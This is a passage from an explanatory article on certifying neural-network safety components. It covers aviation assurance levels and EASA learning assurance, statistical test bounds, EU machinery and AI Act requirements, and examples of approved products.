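Level D software has source code, but the authority does not ask for evidence about it because the worst failure only slightly reduces safety margins or gives the crew a little more work. This also lets manufacturers use existing products whose design documents they cannot obtain. A neural network is similar in that nobody has a document that explains its weights.

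Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built on this difference in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2021). They found that a low-criticality system with machine learning can meet every objective in the existing standards, given certain assumptions about how its developers work. Dmitriev and colleagues then applied the idea to a network that recognises airport signs in camera pictures. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), they raised the system from Level D to Level C by using two dissimilar networks. Aviation guidance allows this because two independent parts would have to fail together.

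The benefit depends on the two networks making independent errors, as it does when several sensors vote on whether a pedestrian is present. Dirt on a sign could mislead both networks. Different designs and careful data management reduce the risk of shared errors but do not prove that it is gone. The method is also hard to extend to Level B, because each network would then need its own Level C evidence, including the low-level requirements that the design avoided.

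The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a more general substitute, which it calls learning assurance. Its 2024 concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. Developers define the operating conditions, show that the data are complete and representative, and keep the training, validation and test data separate. They verify the trained model, then verify it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer. They also have to quantify how well the model will perform on inputs it has never received.

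One simple guarantee of this kind comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For a network tested on *n* randomly chosen pictures, the following holds with probability 1 − δ:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ (2*n*))

With 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 1.2 percentage points, so a measured error rate of 0.5 per cent supports only the claim that the true rate is below 1.7 per cent. Reducing that term to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million pictures. Other formulas give tighter limits when errors are rare, but all of them need a fair sample that was not used to train or select the network. No practicable set of test pictures is enough by itself to show that a system meets aviation's usual limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

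In November 2025, EASA turned this work into a formal regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been drafting a joint process standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for models that finish learning before they enter service. Under the drafts, data and training specialists produce an exact description of the trained model, including its structure, weights and arithmetic. Software developers treat that description as their requirements and implement it under DO-178C. A reviewer can then read the code and check that it calculates what the description specifies, but must still rely on the data and the tests to judge whether the weights are right.

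### What European law requires

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive. Locherer and colleagues explain that safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning will need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the task. The maker can choose between three routes:

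- The notified body examines a sample of the product and its documents, and the maker then monitors its own production.
- The notified body assesses the maker's complete quality system.
- The notified body examines the individual machine that the maker wants to sell.

The documents must describe the capabilities and limits of any safety control that depends on data. They may also have to disclose the safety-related program logic, but a network's program logic explains very little.

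Locherer and colleagues point out that "self-evolving" could mean either any software that acquired its behaviour through training or only software that continues to learn after it is sold. Under the narrower meaning, a network with fixed weights would not need a notified body on this ground, although its code is no easier to read than that of a network that keeps learning.

The EU's AI Act classes such safety components as high-risk. It requires a risk management system, controls on data quality, and tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The Act therefore allows a safety component to have an error rate, whereas the software part of ISO 26262 does not. A notified body can ask for access to the data and the model, demand more evidence, and require the maker to retrain the model. Cars and aircraft fall largely outside these provisions because they have their own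 approval laws.

As passed in 2024, the Act set a date of 2 August 2026 for a list of high-risk uses, including safety components of critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need third-party assessment. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the Machinery Regulation applies to machinery makers first.

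Both laws depend on technical standards for the details. In July 2026, the British standards body BSI published BS EN 18286, which describes the quality management system that the AI Act requires (Lagonsin, 2026, *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*). The standard helps a company organise and document its work, but a well-organised company can still train a network that fails to detect people.

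### What assessors still lack

Locherer and colleagues, two of whom work for the sensor maker ifm, find that notified bodies have no accepted, systematic way to assess a safety component that uses AI. They lack harmonised standards, which would let an assessor presume that a compliant product is lawful. There may also be too few notified bodies with the right expertise, because an authority must first approve each one for both AI and functional safety.

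Ordinary test catalogues are also less reliable for networks. To check that a sensor detects people, a test might use a black cylinder of a fixed size. A conventional sensor that detects the cylinder will probably detect a leg of similar size and darkness, but a network could learn to recognise the cylinder and still miss the leg. Locherer and colleagues suggest that certification bodies keep representative test data secret, supervise projects during development, or approve a catalogue of well-understood models. Secret data seem the most useful option, though testing many versions of the same product would gradually reveal what the data contain.

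Locherer and colleagues mainly propose an assurance argument with precise, measurable claims that the maker continues to check after the sale. For a person detector, the maker could treat five missed detections in a row as a sign that the argument no longer holds. A machine does not register the people it misses, so somebody would have to review recordings, or a second sensor would have to detect the same people. The proposal also requires infrastructure for monitoring and updates, which they concede may be too expensive for small companies and unwelcome to some customers.

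### Has anybody certified a safety-related network?

Some safety-related products that use neural networks have approval. General Monitors sells an infrared flame detector, the FL4000H, that uses a neural network to distinguish flames from other heat sources, and lists it as suitable for SIL 3. The network's input is a few infrared signals, which are much easier to specify and test than a street scene. The rating applies to the whole detector, including its hardware, and does not mean that anyone has read the network's weights.

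In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR in 2018 based on clinical results for one stated use. The software examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. In a study of 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.4 per cent of those with more than mild disease and 89.5 per cent of those without. The agency did not assign it an integrity level like those of IEC 61508.

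Authorities also approve cars whose cameras use neural networks, for example for emergency braking, but the approval covers the vehicle's function, including any other sensors, speed limits and conventional checks. Certificates for a deep network alone, for recognising people or obstacles at a high integrity level, are much harder to find. SMIRK has run only in a simulator, the battery study did not evaluate its monitor, and the airport sign reader is described in its paper's title as "certifiable", which does not mean it has been certified.
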